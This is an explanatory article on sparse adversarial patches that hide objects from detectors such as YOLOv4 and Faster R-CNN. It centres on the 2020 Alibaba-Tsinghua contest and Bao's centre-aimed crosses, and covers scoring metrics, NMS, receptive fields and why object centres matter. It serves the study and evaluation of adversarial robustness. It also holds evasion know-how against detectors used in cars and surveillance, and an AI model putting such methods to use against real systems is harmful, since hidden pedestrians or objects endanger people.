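# Sparse adversarial patches aimed at object centres, and how they transfer between object detectors

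## Object detectors, adversarial patches and the 2020 contest

An object detector is a computer vision system that finds the things in an image, draws a box around each one and names it. Self-driving cars and surveillance systems depend on them. Small, deliberate changes to an image can make a detector fail, and some research looks for changes that make it report nothing at all. In 2020 Alibaba and Tsinghua University ran a contest to do this by changing as few pixels as possible. *Sparse Adversarial Attack to Object Detection* (Bao, 2020) describes one entry, which drew thin crosses over the middle of each object and changed no more than 2% of the image. The crosses removed most of the boxes drawn by the detector YOLOv4, but had far less effect on two detectors that Bao could not inspect.

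### What a detector outputs

In a 500-by-500-pixel photograph of a dog sitting in front of a bicycle, a detector might output a 200-by-200-pixel box for the dog with its top-left corner at (100, 200), the class "dog", and a confidence of 0.92. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, represent each object with four numbers for the box and one for the class. Many detectors also output a probability for every class and an "objectness" score, which estimates whether the box contains an object. Confidence here means whichever score the detector uses to decide whether to keep the box. The object centre is the midpoint of the box, (200, 300) in this example, which probably falls on the dog's chest. A bicycle's centre may fall in a gap in the frame, where the background shows through.

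A detector first produces thousands of candidate boxes, many of them near-copies of each other, and then filters them in two steps. Suppose three candidates matter in this picture: box A on the dog, with confidence 0.92; box B, the same size but 20 pixels further right, with confidence 0.81; and box C on the bicycle, with confidence 0.40.

The confidence threshold comes first. In the 2020 contest, YOLOv4 kept boxes scoring above 0.5 and Faster R-CNN kept those above 0.3, according to the winners' paper, *Efficient Warm Restart Adversarial Attack for Object Detection* (Liu, Zhu and Huang, 2020). YOLOv4 would therefore drop box C, while Faster R-CNN would keep it.

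Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicate boxes. It measures the overlap between two boxes by their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. A and B share 180 × 200 = 36,000 pixels and together cover 44,000, so their IoU is 0.82. NMS keeps the higher-scoring A and deletes B because their IoU exceeds a set threshold. Researchers also use IoU to judge whether a predicted box matches a real object, often with a threshold of 0.5, as in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025).

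The duplicates make an attack harder. If a perturbation lowers A's score from 0.92 to 0.2 but doesn't change B's, A no longer suppresses B and the detector reports the dog at 0.81. To hide the dog, the attacker has to lower the score of every candidate box on it below the threshold.

### One-stage, two-stage and transformer detectors

A one-stage detector predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. Early versions of YOLO ("you only look once") divide the image into a grid, and each cell predicts a few boxes with a confidence for each. YOLOv4, from 2020, starts from anchor boxes, which are template rectangles of various shapes spread over the image, and adjusts them to fit. *Fooling Object Detectors*, by Zhang, Wang and Ruan, explains that YOLOv4 gives each box one number for the chance that it contains an object. This helps an attacker, who has a single number per box to lower.

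Faster R-CNN is the standard two-stage detector. Its first stage, the region proposal network, slides a small window over a feature map, the grid of numbers that earlier layers compute from the image. In the original design, it tries nine anchor boxes at each position, in three sizes and three proportions. The second stage classifies the promising regions and corrects their edges. It chooses among the object classes and one extra class, "background", and keeps a box if the most probable class is an object class with a probability above the threshold. Unlike YOLOv4, Faster R-CNN has no separate confidence score.

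It also has far more candidate regions. *DPATCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) puts the number at about 20,000. Bao used a later version that searches the image at several scales, and counted more than 100,000, over ten times as many as in YOLOv4.

Several groups found Faster R-CNN harder to attack than YOLOv4, but they disagree on why. Wu, Dai and Xia (2020) argue in *DPAttack* that Faster R-CNN's feature map is only 4 times smaller than the image in each direction, compared with 32 times for YOLOv4, so each feature depends on a smaller area and a local disturbance affects fewer features. Zhang and colleagues point to Faster R-CNN's score threshold of 0.3, which forces the attacker to push scores lower. The contest fixed both the architectures and the thresholds, so its results cannot separate the two explanations.

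Transformer detectors, beginning with DETR in 2020, predict objects as a set. The network has a fixed number of slots, and each slot outputs one box or nothing. During training, a matching procedure pairs each labelled object with exactly one slot, which teaches the network not to produce duplicates, so it needs no NMS. Nguyen and colleagues class these detectors as one-stage and anchor-free. Bao's case for attacking the object centre rests partly on how NMS treats off-centre boxes, which does not apply to DETR. None of the contest entries with a published description built its attack on a transformer detector.

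### Adversarial examples and the limits on them

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a neural network give a wrong output. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in image classifiers in 2013. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to an image $x$, choosing $\delta$ to minimise a loss $L_{adv}(x+\delta)$ that falls as the attack succeeds. The network's gradients show which way to change each pixel to lower the loss, and the attacker takes many small steps in that direction.

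An attack on a detector can hide objects, make it detect objects that are not there, change labels, or slow the system down by flooding NMS with false boxes. The contest and Bao's paper concern only hiding objects, which Bao calls an evasion attack.

A white-box attacker has the detector's weights and can use them to compute gradients. A black-box attacker has neither weights nor gradients, though some can still submit images and see the detector's outputs. Black-box attackers commonly build the perturbation on a white-box surrogate detector and hope that it transfers to the hidden one. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) still takes this approach. It assumes full knowledge of one person detector during training, then tests on detectors unknown to the attacker. Attacking an ensemble of several surrogates at once is a way to look for weaknesses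 that detectors share. Nguyen and colleagues write the joint loss as a weighted sum of the losses on the individual surrogates.

Without a limit on $\delta$, the task would be trivial, because the attacker could paint the whole picture grey. Much work on invisible noise limits the size of each change, for instance by capping the $L_\infty$ norm, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, which is the largest change to any single value. If the cap is 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, an attacker may alter all 250,000 pixels of a 500 × 500 image, but none by more than 8 levels.

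The $L_0$ norm counts changed pixels and ignores how far each one moves:

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \#\{\, i : \delta_i \neq 0 \,\}$$

where $i$ runs over the pixels, so a pixel counts once even if all three of its colour values change. A budget of 2% allows 5,000 pixels in the same image, and each may go from black to white. The result is plainly visible. The attacker can spend the 5,000 pixels on a solid square about 70 pixels wide, or on a cross of two lines, each 5 pixels thick, that spans the entire image.

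Gradient methods cope badly with a count, because a pixel either has changed or has not. Bao avoided the difficulty by fixing a mask $M$ in advance, a grid with ones where change is allowed and zeros elsewhere, and optimising only the colours $P$ inside it:

$$x' = x \odot (1-M) + P \odot M$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The $L_0$ norm can then never exceed the number of pixels that the mask opens.

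### From the square patch to thin lines

Whole-image noise can be invisible, but an attacker can use it only if they control the image file. As Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) observe in *RPAttack*, an attacker cannot alter an entire street scene. In 2017, Brown and colleagues at Google instead confined the change to a compact patch with no limit on its colours. They trained the patch at random positions, sizes and rotations so that a classifier would label the image as, for example, a "toaster" wherever the patch lay.

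Liu, Yang and colleagues pasted the toaster patch into test images and found that it did not fool the detector Faster R-CNN, which still detected everything else in view. They argued that a classifier gives only one answer per picture, whereas a patch must influence thousands of separate regions to fool a detector. Their replacement, DPatch, was by default a 40 × 40 square in the top-left corner of the image. They trained it on both the box coordinates and the class so that the detector would treat the patch as the only region worth classifying.

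They measured the damage in mean average precision (mAP), a standard accuracy score that depends on both boxes and labels. A 20 × 20 patch that imitated a television, trained for about 200,000 iterations, cut Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.10% to 0.98%. A patch trained on YOLO cut Faster R-CNN's mAP to 1.72%, an early sign that such attacks could transfer. A patch that imitated a bicycle left mAP at 25.14% in a fixed corner and 25.51% at random places, so the choice of class made a large difference and position made almost none.

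DPatch works regardless of position, but this is weak evidence against aiming an evasion attack at object centres, because DPatch had a different goal. It works as a decoy, and when it succeeds the detector still outputs a box around the patch. An evasion attack has to leave no boxes, so a decoy counts as a partial failure. Huang and colleagues make a related point about mAP, which drops whenever a box or a label changes, so ruining it is much easier than hiding every object.

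Sparse patches lie between the two older forms. They change few pixels, as a compact patch does, but spread them over a wide area, as noise does. Bao objected that squares and circles concentrate the changed pixels in one spot, but granted that they are easier to use in the physical world. The field seems to have favoured compact patches for that reason. *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images* (2023) separates whole-image attacks, pixel-limited attacks and Brown-type patches, and finds that the second had received little attention. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes a general shift towards large changes in one local area. Much of the early work on sparse patches came out of a single contest.

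### The Alibaba-Tsinghua challenge

The Alibaba-Tsinghua Adversarial Challenge on Object Detection ran on Tianchi, Alibaba's competition platform, and drew 1,701 teams. *Proceedings of the CIKM AnalytiCup 2020* (CEUR Workshop Proceedings, 2021) lists it as the second of two challenges attached to CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management, in October 2020.

The organisers took 1,000 images from the 2017 test set of COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, and resized them to 500 × 500 pixels. Entrants submitted altered copies under two rules, which Zhang and colleagues state most exactly. They could change at most 2% of the pixels in an image, and the changed pixels could form no more than ten regions, where pixels that touch at a side or a corner belong to the same region. The rules did not limit how much each pixel could change. Entries scored higher for removing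 more of the detectors' bounding boxes and for changing fewer pixels.

The region rule shaped the entries considerably. Without it, an attacker could pick the 5,000 most sensitive pixels wherever they lay. The rule requires attackers to join scattered pixels, and a thin line does this with the fewest pixels. If an image has more than ten objects, an attacker cannot put a separate mark on each.

Entrants received the weights of YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN. Both detectors resize their input, YOLOv4 to 608 × 608 and Faster R-CNN to 800 × 800 in the contest's set-up, so a one-pixel line reaches the network blurred across its neighbours. Two further detectors stayed hidden and counted towards the final score. At least five entries have a published description:

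| Place | Entry | What the team drew |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Liu, Zhu and Huang | Lines joining the most sensitive pixels |
| 2 | Wu and colleagues (DPAttack) | Stars and grids centred on each box |
| 4 | Bao | Crosses centred on each box |
| 7 | Zhao and colleagues (Object Hider) | Squares thinned into grids |
| 17 | Zhang and colleagues (HNM-PGD) | Compact areas around sensitive pixels |

The DPAttack paper reports second place in the contest, but a copy of its code page, *DPAttack* by Wu-Shudeng, lists third. *Object Hider* (Zhao, Yan and Wei, 2020) gives only "top 7", and the exact rank comes from its code page, *DetDak* by FenHua (2020).

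The winners scored 3,761 and the seventeenth-placed team 2,414.87. The maximum was 8,000, from four detectors, 1,000 images and at most 2 points for each pairing, so the winners earned less than half of the possible points. All five teams finished in the top 1%, and their papers don't report what the other 1,696 or so teams tried, or how often a cross or a grid did badly. Huang and colleagues reused the contest images in 2021 to compare a new method with DPAttack and Object Hider.

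The names of the two hidden detectors appear never to have been published. The organisers' description, which FenHua reproduces in Chinese, calls all four targets recent and state of the art but names only YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN. None of the five papers identifies the other two. Bao calls them "completely different" in one place and "unknown" in another, but gives no evidence that they differ. They may have been one-stage or two-stage detectors, or close relatives of the two that entrants already had. A low score on them could therefore mean that an attack fails on an unfamiliar architecture, or only that it fails on a familiar kind of network with different weights.

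## How an attack is scored

### The contest formula

The contest gave each altered image a separate score on each detector. Bao writes the evasion score of an image $x$, altered to $x'$, on a detector $m$ as

$$S(x,x',m)=\left(2-\frac{\sum_k R_k}{5000}\right)\left(1-\frac{\min\{B(x,m),\,B(x',m)\}}{B(x,m)}\right)$$

$R_k$ is the number of pixels in the $k$-th region, so the sum is the total number of changed pixels, and 5,000 is the pixel budget. The first bracket falls from almost 2 for a single changed pixel to 1 for the full budget. $B(x,m)$ is the number of boxes the detector outputs for the original image, and $B(x',m)$ is the number for the altered one, so the second bracket is the share of boxes removed. The minimum caps the remaining share at 1, so an attack that adds boxes scores zero rather than below zero.

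An image would score exactly 2 only if every box vanished with no pixel changed. With one pixel changed, an image can score at most 1.9998, so the maximum for 1,000 images is 1,999.8 per detector. An attack that removed every box from all 1,000 images but always used the full pixel budget would score 1,000.

Suppose a detector finds eight objects in an image. Attack A changes 1,200 pixels and leaves two boxes. Attack B changes 4,000 pixels and leaves none.

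- Attack A: (2 − 0.24) × (1 − 2/8) = 1.76 × 0.75 = 1.32
- Attack B: (2 − 0.80) × (1 − 0) = 1.20 × 1 = 1.20

Attack A scores higher, although it leaves two objects visible. Attack B would have to clear the image with fewer than 3,400 pixels to beat it. Leaving an object visible may therefore give the best score. Starting from attack A, hiding a seventh object raises the score only if it takes fewer than about 1,257 more pixels.

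The number of pixels changed still affects the score less than the number of boxes removed. Using the whole pixel budget can only halve the score, while failing to remove any box reduces it to zero. An attack that removes half the boxes with a few pixels scores about 1, the same as one that removes all of them with 5,000.

The final score is the sum over all images and detectors, so every image has equal weight. The only box in a sparse scene counts as much as all eight boxes in the example together. The same altered image goes to all four detectors, so any pixels added to defeat Faster R-CNN also lower the score on YOLOv4. According to the organisers' description, as FenHua reproduces it, using fewer patches raises the score, but the formula has no term for the number of patches. Ten regions of 100 pixels reduce the score by the same amount as one region of 1,000 pixels, and the number of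 regions matters only because it is capped.

### What a box count leaves out

The formula compares the detector's output on the patched image with its output on the original, without using human labels. A pedestrian that the detector missed in the original image therefore does not affect the score. If the detector mistook a shadow for a dog, removing that false detection counts as much as hiding a real dog.

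The positions and labels of the boxes also don't affect the count. If an attack hides all eight objects but the detector draws five new boxes on the background, the second bracket is 1 − 5/8 = 0.375, as if five of the objects were still detected. With eight new boxes, the attack scores zero, the same as an unaltered image. Wu and colleagues designed their loss partly to prevent such false boxes. Making the detector label a dog as a cat adds nothing to the score, because the number of boxes stays the same. The count can also overstate an attack's success. If two people stand close together and the detector replaces their two boxes with one around both, the attack is credited with removing a box although it hid no one.

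*Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (2025) uses an uncapped ratio of boxes after the attack to boxes before it. Zero means that every box has gone, and a value above 1 means that extra boxes have appeared. The paper also sums the IoU between every original box and every new one, then averages the sum over the frames of a video. This average falls when boxes move away from the objects, even if the number of boxes stays the same. Neither measure depends on the class assigned to each box.

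A more recent scheme, from Liang, Luo and Yuan's *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026), sorts failures by type. They trained a separate square patch against each of eleven models and placed it at the centre of the one person in each picture. A failure is an omission if the model returns nothing, a substitution if it boxes the patch instead of the person, and a displacement if its box matches neither. On street scenes, the patch made YOLO11s fail in 86.1% of the images that counted, and omissions made up 81.5 of those percentage points. Grounding DINO-Tiny, which searches for whatever a text prompt names, failed in 62.1%, but omissions made up only 8.8 points. In most of its failures, it still drew a box, but in the wrong place. Counting boxes is therefore a fair way to measure hiding on a YOLO detector, but it would miss most failures of this newer, text-prompted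 kind.

The confidence threshold determines which candidates count as boxes. If an attack lowers every candidate on a dog to 0.40, the dog is no longer detected by YOLOv4, whose threshold is 0.5, and the attack gets full credit. Faster R-CNN, whose threshold is 0.3, still detects the dog, so the attack gets no credit there. A lower threshold also adds weak boxes to the original count, and removing a box at 0.31, which takes only a small change, raises the score as much as removing one at 0.99. The lower threshold can therefore make Faster R-CNN look either harder or easier to attack. In a test on 100 images, Zhang and colleagues, the seventeenth-placed team, found that a larger pixel limit improved the score on Faster R-CNN but not on YOLOv4. They attributed the difference to the threshold.

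### Other measures and the questions they answer

Wu and colleagues report three measures besides the contest score. The full-success rate is the share of images in which every box has disappeared. The box ratio is the number of boxes left across all altered images, divided by the number across all the originals. The average pixel share is the mean percentage of pixels changed.

The box ratio pools boxes across all images, so crowded scenes dominate it. If an attack hides the only object in each of nine images but none of the twenty in a tenth, its full-success rate is 90% and its box ratio is 20/29, or 69%.

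Which patch shape scores best can depend on the measure. Of the single shapes that Wu and colleagues tried on Faster R-CNN, a grid of three horizontal and three vertical lines cleared the most images, a full-size star left the fewest boxes, a smaller star had the highest contest score, and a plain cross changed the fewest pixels.

Huang and colleagues split the contest score into its two factors. Their area score is 2 minus the fraction of the pixel budget used, or zero if the attack exceeds the budget. The contest's formula has no such cut-off and would give 0.8 to an attack that removed every detection from an image by changing 6,000 pixels, so the limit has to be a separate rule. Their average area score of 1.839 on one set of images means that the attack changed about 0.32% of the pixels.

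Their box score, as printed, is the number of boxes removed. But the averages they report never exceed 1, and equal 1 when every object is hidden, so the score seems to be the share of boxes removed. They multiply the two scores for each detector and add the products, so the maximum for two detectors is 4.

Other measures count objects instead of boxes. The attack success rate is the fraction of the original objects that the detector fails to detect correctly under attack. A detection usually counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) uses nearly the same measure for hiding attacks, called the "disappearance rate", and measures relabelling separately.

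Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours*, attack one chosen object per image. Their successful detection rate is the share of cases in which the detector still reports a box with an IoU above 0.5 on that object and a confidence above the threshold. A lower rate means a stronger attack. Detectors miss some objects even without an attack (YOLOv3 found only 92.1% of the chosen people), so the rate has to be compared with its value on clean images.

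Attacks A and B come out as follows, if the two boxes that survive attack A have not moved and no new ones appear:

| Measure | Question | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion score | How many boxes went, and at what cost in pixels? | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| Full-success rate | In how many images did every box go? | 0% | 100% |
| Box ratio | What share of boxes is left? | 25% | 0% |
| Average pixel share | How much of the image changed? | 0.48% | 1.6% |
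| Area score | How much of the budget is unspent? | 1.76 | 1.20 |
| Box score | What share of boxes went? | 0.75 | 1 |
| Attack success rate | What share of objects did the detector lose? | 75% | 100% |
| Successful detection rate | Does the detector still find one chosen object? | 0% or 100%, depending on the object | 0% |

The full-success rate is the natural measure for an attacker who wants to hide every object in a scene, and by that measure attack A fails. If the attacker wants to hide one person, only the successful detection rate matters. The evasion score suits a contest that rewards changing few pixels.

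### Why mean average precision is easy to lower

Many attack papers report how far mean average precision (mAP) falls. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. To calculate average precision for one class, an evaluator goes through its boxes from the most to the least confident and tracks both quantities. With $P_i$ and $R_i$ for the precision and recall at step $i$,

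$$AP=\sum_i (R_{i+1}-R_i)\,P_{i+1}$$

which approximates the area under the curve of precision against recall. The mean over all classes is the mAP.

An attack that hides every object brings mAP to zero, but mAP can also collapse when the detector still finds every object. Suppose an image contains one person in a 200 × 200 box, and after the attack the detector boxes only the top 90 rows. The IoU is 0.45, so the new box counts as a false positive and the person counts as missed. Average precision drops from 1 to 0, although the detector still reports a person there. If the attack changes the label instead, average precision for the original class also drops to 0.

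False boxes lower mAP too. Suppose a detector under attack still finds all eight objects of a class correctly but also draws eight false boxes with higher confidence. By the formula above, average precision drops from 1 to about 0.34. This attack would score zero in the contest because it removes no boxes.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* gives real cases in which a patch split one person's box into several overlapping boxes or shrank it. The mAP fell almost to zero on these images, yet no person went completely undetected, so a self-driving car would still have braked. The attack success rate can also overstate an attack in this way because it relies on the same IoU threshold, though extra false boxes do not affect it.

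Under the paper's replacement, the practical attack success rate, a person counts as hidden only if no predicted box touches their original box, and an image counts as a success if at least one person in it is hidden. The first rule is strict and the second lenient, so the new rate can be higher or lower than the old one. For one patch trained on YOLOv2 and tested on YOLOv3, the attack success rate was 52.28% and the practical rate was 36.16%. For another, trained on YOLOv3 and tested on YOLOv4, the rates were 30.32% and 35.34%. Attack A, with six of its eight objects gone, would probably count as a complete success.

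mAP has the advantage of including boxes at many confidence levels, so it doesn't depend on a single threshold. But how far it falls also depends on where it starts. Some attack papers treat the detector's output on the clean image as the truth, so mAP starts at 100%. Others use human labels, as Huang and colleagues do, starting from 81.7%.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Two attacks with the same percentage budget may be allowed to change very different numbers of pixels. The contest's 2% refers to the whole image, while Zhang, Zhu and colleagues allow 5% of the object's area in their main tests on COCO. For an object that fills a tenth of a 500 × 500 image, this is 1,250 pixels, or 0.5% of the image. For one that fills 60%, it is 7,500 pixels, or 3%, which would break the contest's rule. They also raise the limit to around 15% of the object's area for their tests on unseen detectors.

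The number of regions affects the score by itself. On the contest images, Huang and colleagues scored 3.149 out of 4 with the limit of ten regions and 3.573 without it. Only the lower score is comparable with the contest entries, and even that one may not be. Huang and colleagues describe their Faster R-CNN as using ResNet-101 to extract features, while Bao used the contest's version with the smaller ResNet-50. If that description also applies to their tests on the contest images, the two attacks were tested on different detectors.

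Comparing total scores also requires care, because they can cover different numbers of detectors. The winners' 3,761 is a sum over four detectors. Zhao and colleagues report 3,071, but that covers only the two white-box detectors, so the maximum possible total is half as high.

Results can also be compared only if they come from the same images, and it isn't always clear that they do. Wu and colleagues report that a grid with two lines each way removed every box from YOLOv4 while changing 0.87% of the pixels. By the contest's formula, this should score 1,565 over 1,000 images, but they report 1,457. All their full-success rates for single shapes are also close to multiples of 1/52. They may have measured the rates on a sample of 52 images and the scores on the full set, though they mention no such sample.

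An attack that gets six tries per image has an easily overlooked advantage over one that gets a single try, regardless of the shapes used. Wu and colleagues tried several shapes on each image and kept the one that scored best. Zhao and colleagues did much the same with grids of different density and size.

Any mark on an object may hide it simply by covering it, so a fair test also needs a control. Liang and colleagues first paste a plain grey square of the same size and keep only the set $G$ of images in which the model still finds the person. Their conditional attack success rate is

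$$\text{cASR}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G} f_i$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the adversarial patch breaks the detection in image $i$ and 0 otherwise. The five published contest entries report no such control. A thin cross covers much less of an object than a square does, so the correction might be small, but scoring the same crosses in plain grey would have settled how much of the effect came from the optimised colours.

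Thresholds should be the same for every attack on a given detector, and ideally an attack should push confidence well below them. The contest gave full credit for a box whose confidence ended at 0.49 on YOLOv4, though a slight change in the image might bring it back. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test for its attack, PatchBandit. The attack succeeds only if confidence in the class that scored highest in the original image falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or below.

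The test is applied to the plain altered image. Many attacks train a patch under random rotations and changes of lighting, and success averaged over these variations can hide a failure on the ordinary view. The average is therefore recorded separately, along with the patch's area and the number of queries to the detector. However, the test covers only one class, so an attack can pass by changing an object's label. In one example, a boat detected with 0.91 confidence becomes a cat with 0.92. This change would earn no points under the contest's box count.

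Existing benchmarks fill few of these gaps for sparse patches. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compares many detectors by mAP, but its attacks can change every pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, so its rankings are a poor guide to attacks that can change only a limited number of pixels. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* recommends scoring defences by average precision and attack success rate, because a defence's accuracy at locating the patch does not reliably show whether it restores the detections.

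Comparisons of transfer depend on which surrogates and hidden detectors are used. The contest winners used only the two detectors supplied, while Zhao and colleagues added a third, EfficientDet, to help choose where to place their patches. The contest kept its hidden detectors secret, which stopped entrants from building an attack around them but also leaves it unknown how similar they are to the surrogates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues name all 15 of their unseen detectors. Several, such as Cascade R-CNN and Dynamic R-CNN, are closely related to Faster R-CNN, one of their surrogates, so an average over the 15 would depend heavily on how many such detectors the list contains.

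## Why an object's centre matters to a detector

Bao put the crosses on object centres for two reasons. Bao argues that the centre "plays a vital role" in detecting an object during training, and that after prediction, NMS is more likely to erase boxes that lie too far from the centre. Bao calls the centre's weakness an "assumption" and reports no test of it. The claim about training is right for YOLO-type detectors, although Bao's example does not show it. The claim about NMS is mostly wrong. Neither claim explains why the pixels at the centre should matter more than other pixels on the object.

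### The grid cell that contains the centre

Bao's example is that YOLOv4 gives each object the anchor box that most resembles it in shape. An older rule concerns location. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) divided the image into a 7 × 7 grid and assigned each object to the cell containing its centre, which had to detect it. *YOLOv4* (Bochkovskiy, Wang and Liao, 2020) kept this arrangement by reusing the prediction layers of YOLOv3, which work on three grids whose neighbouring cells are 8, 16 and 32 pixels apart (the stride). The coarsest grid handles the largest objects.

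The dog from the first example has a 200 × 200 box centred on (200, 300) in a 500 × 500 image. On the stride-32 grid, the assignment works like this:

1. YOLOv4 enlarges the image to 608 × 608, a factor of 1.216. The dog's box becomes about 243 pixels wide, and its centre moves to (243.2, 364.8).
2. The grid has 608 / 32 = 19 cells each way. Dividing the centre by 32 gives (7.6, 11.4), so it lies in column 7 and row 11, counting from zero.
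3. This cell has to output the dog's position. YOLOv3 computes the centre of a predicted box as $b_x=\sigma(t_x)+c_x$ and $b_y=\sigma(t_y)+c_y$, where $(c_x,c_y)$ is the cell, $t_x$ and $t_y$ are the network's raw outputs, and $\sigma$ squeezes them to between 0 and 1. Here $\sigma(t_x)$ should be 0.6 and $\sigma(t_y)$ should be 0.4.
4. The dog's box touches 9 columns and 9 rows, or 81 cells. The other 80 do not contain the centre, and the original YOLO's training pushes their confidence towards zero.

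In the original photograph, the responsible cell covers about 26 × 26 pixels of the dog's chest. An attacker who lowers the cell's confidence below the threshold removes the detection it was trained to make for the dog. This is slightly harder with YOLOv4, because it trains several anchors in the cell to detect the same object if they fit it well enough.

The rule applies only during training, however, so a neighbouring cell can still detect the dog at test time. Redmon and colleagues note that several cells can locate an object well if it is large or near a cell border, and that NMS removes the extra boxes. The cell in column 8 can place a box centre at its left edge, 12.8 pixels from the true centre. If the box is the right size, its IoU with the dog's box is 0.90. Bochkovskiy and colleagues made this easier by multiplying $\sigma$ by a factor slightly above 1, because predicted centres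 could barely reach the edge of a cell under the older formula. Suppressing the responsible cell's prediction may therefore not hide the dog.

### Which pixels influence that cell

The responsible cell is a position in the network's output, but an attacker changes pixels in the input. The receptive field of an output is the part of the image that can affect it. Bochkovskiy and colleagues report that YOLOv4's backbone, the network that extracts its features, has a receptive field of 725 × 725 pixels, larger than the whole resized image. In principle, a pixel in the corner of the photograph can therefore affect the cell on the dog's chest. If all pixels had equal influence, an attacker would have no reason to aim at the centre.

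Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that pixels in the middle of a receptive field influence the output much more than pixels near its edge. The middle pixels have more influence because more paths through the network connect them to the output. The paper measures a pixel's influence by the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel, which is how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly.

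Three layers that each combine 3 × 3 neighbouring values give a receptive field of 7 × 7 pixels. Along a single row, the number of paths from each of the seven pixels to the output is

$$1,\;3,\;6,\;7,\;6,\;3,\;1$$

In two dimensions the counts multiply, so the middle pixel has 7 × 7 = 49 paths and a corner pixel has one. If all the weights are equal, the middle pixel has 49 times as much influence as a corner pixel. As the number of layers grows, the counts approach a bell curve. For $n$ layers with $k \times k$ windows, the curve's standard deviation is $\sqrt{n(k^2-1)/12}$, so the influential area widens with $\sqrt{n}$ while the full receptive field widens with $n$. With 100 layers of 3 × 3 windows, the field is 201 pixels wide, but about 95% of the influence along a row comes from the middle 33 pixels.

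Luo and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern in real networks, which have unequal weights and other complications. One network, trained to label every pixel of street scenes, had a theoretical receptive field of 505 × 505 pixels, but the area with appreciable influence was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 afterwards.

Training makes the cell at the dog's centre responsible for detecting the dog, and that cell depends most on the pixels around it. Bao's argument relies on this connection. *DSLA* (2022) makes the same connection for another detector, FCOS. It argues that locations far from the middle of a box cannot capture enough information about the object.

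The centre may not be a sharp weak spot, though. Luo and colleagues examined two trained networks, an image classifier and the street-scene network, and neither was a detector. If YOLOv4's effective field took up the same fraction of its theoretical field, it would be about 215 pixels across, nearly as wide as the enlarged dog. The chest would matter most, but the head and legs would matter too. YOLOv4 also has a pooling block that takes the largest value over windows of up to 13 × 13 cells. On a 19 × 19 grid, this gives distant pixels a much shorter path to the responsible cell. Derivatives describe the effect of small changes, so they may not predict the effect of a sparse patch, which can turn a black pixel white.

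### Non-maximum suppression does not measure distance from the centre

NMS compares predicted boxes with one another and has no information about where the real object's centre is. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Distance-IoU Loss*, point out that standard NMS uses only a box's overlap with a higher-scoring one. Suppose the IoU threshold is 0.5 and the highest-scoring box fits the dog exactly. NMS deletes a box of the same size 20 pixels to the right, like box B in the first example, but keeps one 100 pixels to the right because its IoU is only 0.33, even though it is further from the dog's centre.

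Zheng and colleagues proposed a variant, DIoU-NMS, that does take distance into account, but in the opposite direction to Bao's claim. It deletes a box only if

$$\text{IoU}-\frac{\rho^2}{c^2}\ge\varepsilon$$

where $\rho$ is the distance between the centres of the two boxes, $c$ is the diagonal of the smallest rectangle that encloses both, and $\varepsilon$ is the threshold. The reasoning is that two boxes with distant centres probably belong to different objects. With a threshold of 0.5, a box 65 pixels to the right of the dog has an IoU of 0.51, so standard NMS deletes it. The distance term lowers the figure to 0.47, and DIoU-NMS keeps the box. Bochkovskiy and colleagues list DIoU-NMS among the parts of YOLOv4. If the contest's copy used it, being far from the centre made a box slightly safer.

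Bao's claim fits FCOS much better. *FCOS* (2019) describes a one-stage detector without anchor boxes, in which every location inside an object can predict a box. Locations far from the centre produced many poor boxes, so the network also estimates a "center-ness" score for each location:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\min(l,r)}{\max(l,r)}\cdot\frac{\min(t,b)}{\max(t,b)}}$$

Here $l$, $r$, $t$ and $b$ are the distances from the location to the left, right, top and bottom of the box. At the dog's centre the score is 1. At a point 50 pixels to the left, it is $\sqrt{50/150}$, or 0.58. FCOS multiplies the class score by this number before NMS, as *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) explains, so a class score of 0.80 at that point becomes 0.46. NMS then keeps a box predicted at the centre over this one, even if both fit the dog equally well.

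The multiplication causes this effect, not NMS. Once an attack removes the strongest box, NMS no longer suppresses its neighbours, as in the first example. Center-ness helps the attacker because it lowers the neighbours' scores from the start, and some may already be below the confidence threshold. YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN, the two known detectors in the contest, have no center-ness score.

### CenterNet and its runner-up pixels

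CenterNet depends on the centre more directly than any of these detectors. It represents each object as a single point, the midpoint of its box (Zhou, Wang and Krähenbühl, *Objects as Points*, 2019). The network outputs a heatmap for each class, with one cell for every 4 × 4 block of pixels. A cell counts as a peak if its value is at least as high as those of its eight neighbours, and CenterNet keeps the 100 highest peaks per class instead of using NMS. At each peak, it predicts the width and height of the box and a small correction to the centre's position.

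At CenterNet's training resolution of 512 × 512, the dog's centre is at (204.8, 307.2), which corresponds to (51.2, 76.8) on the heatmap. The target is therefore a peak in cell (51, 76), with a correction of (0.2, 0.8). If the dog heatmap has no peak there or nearby, CenterNet cannot output a box centred on the dog.

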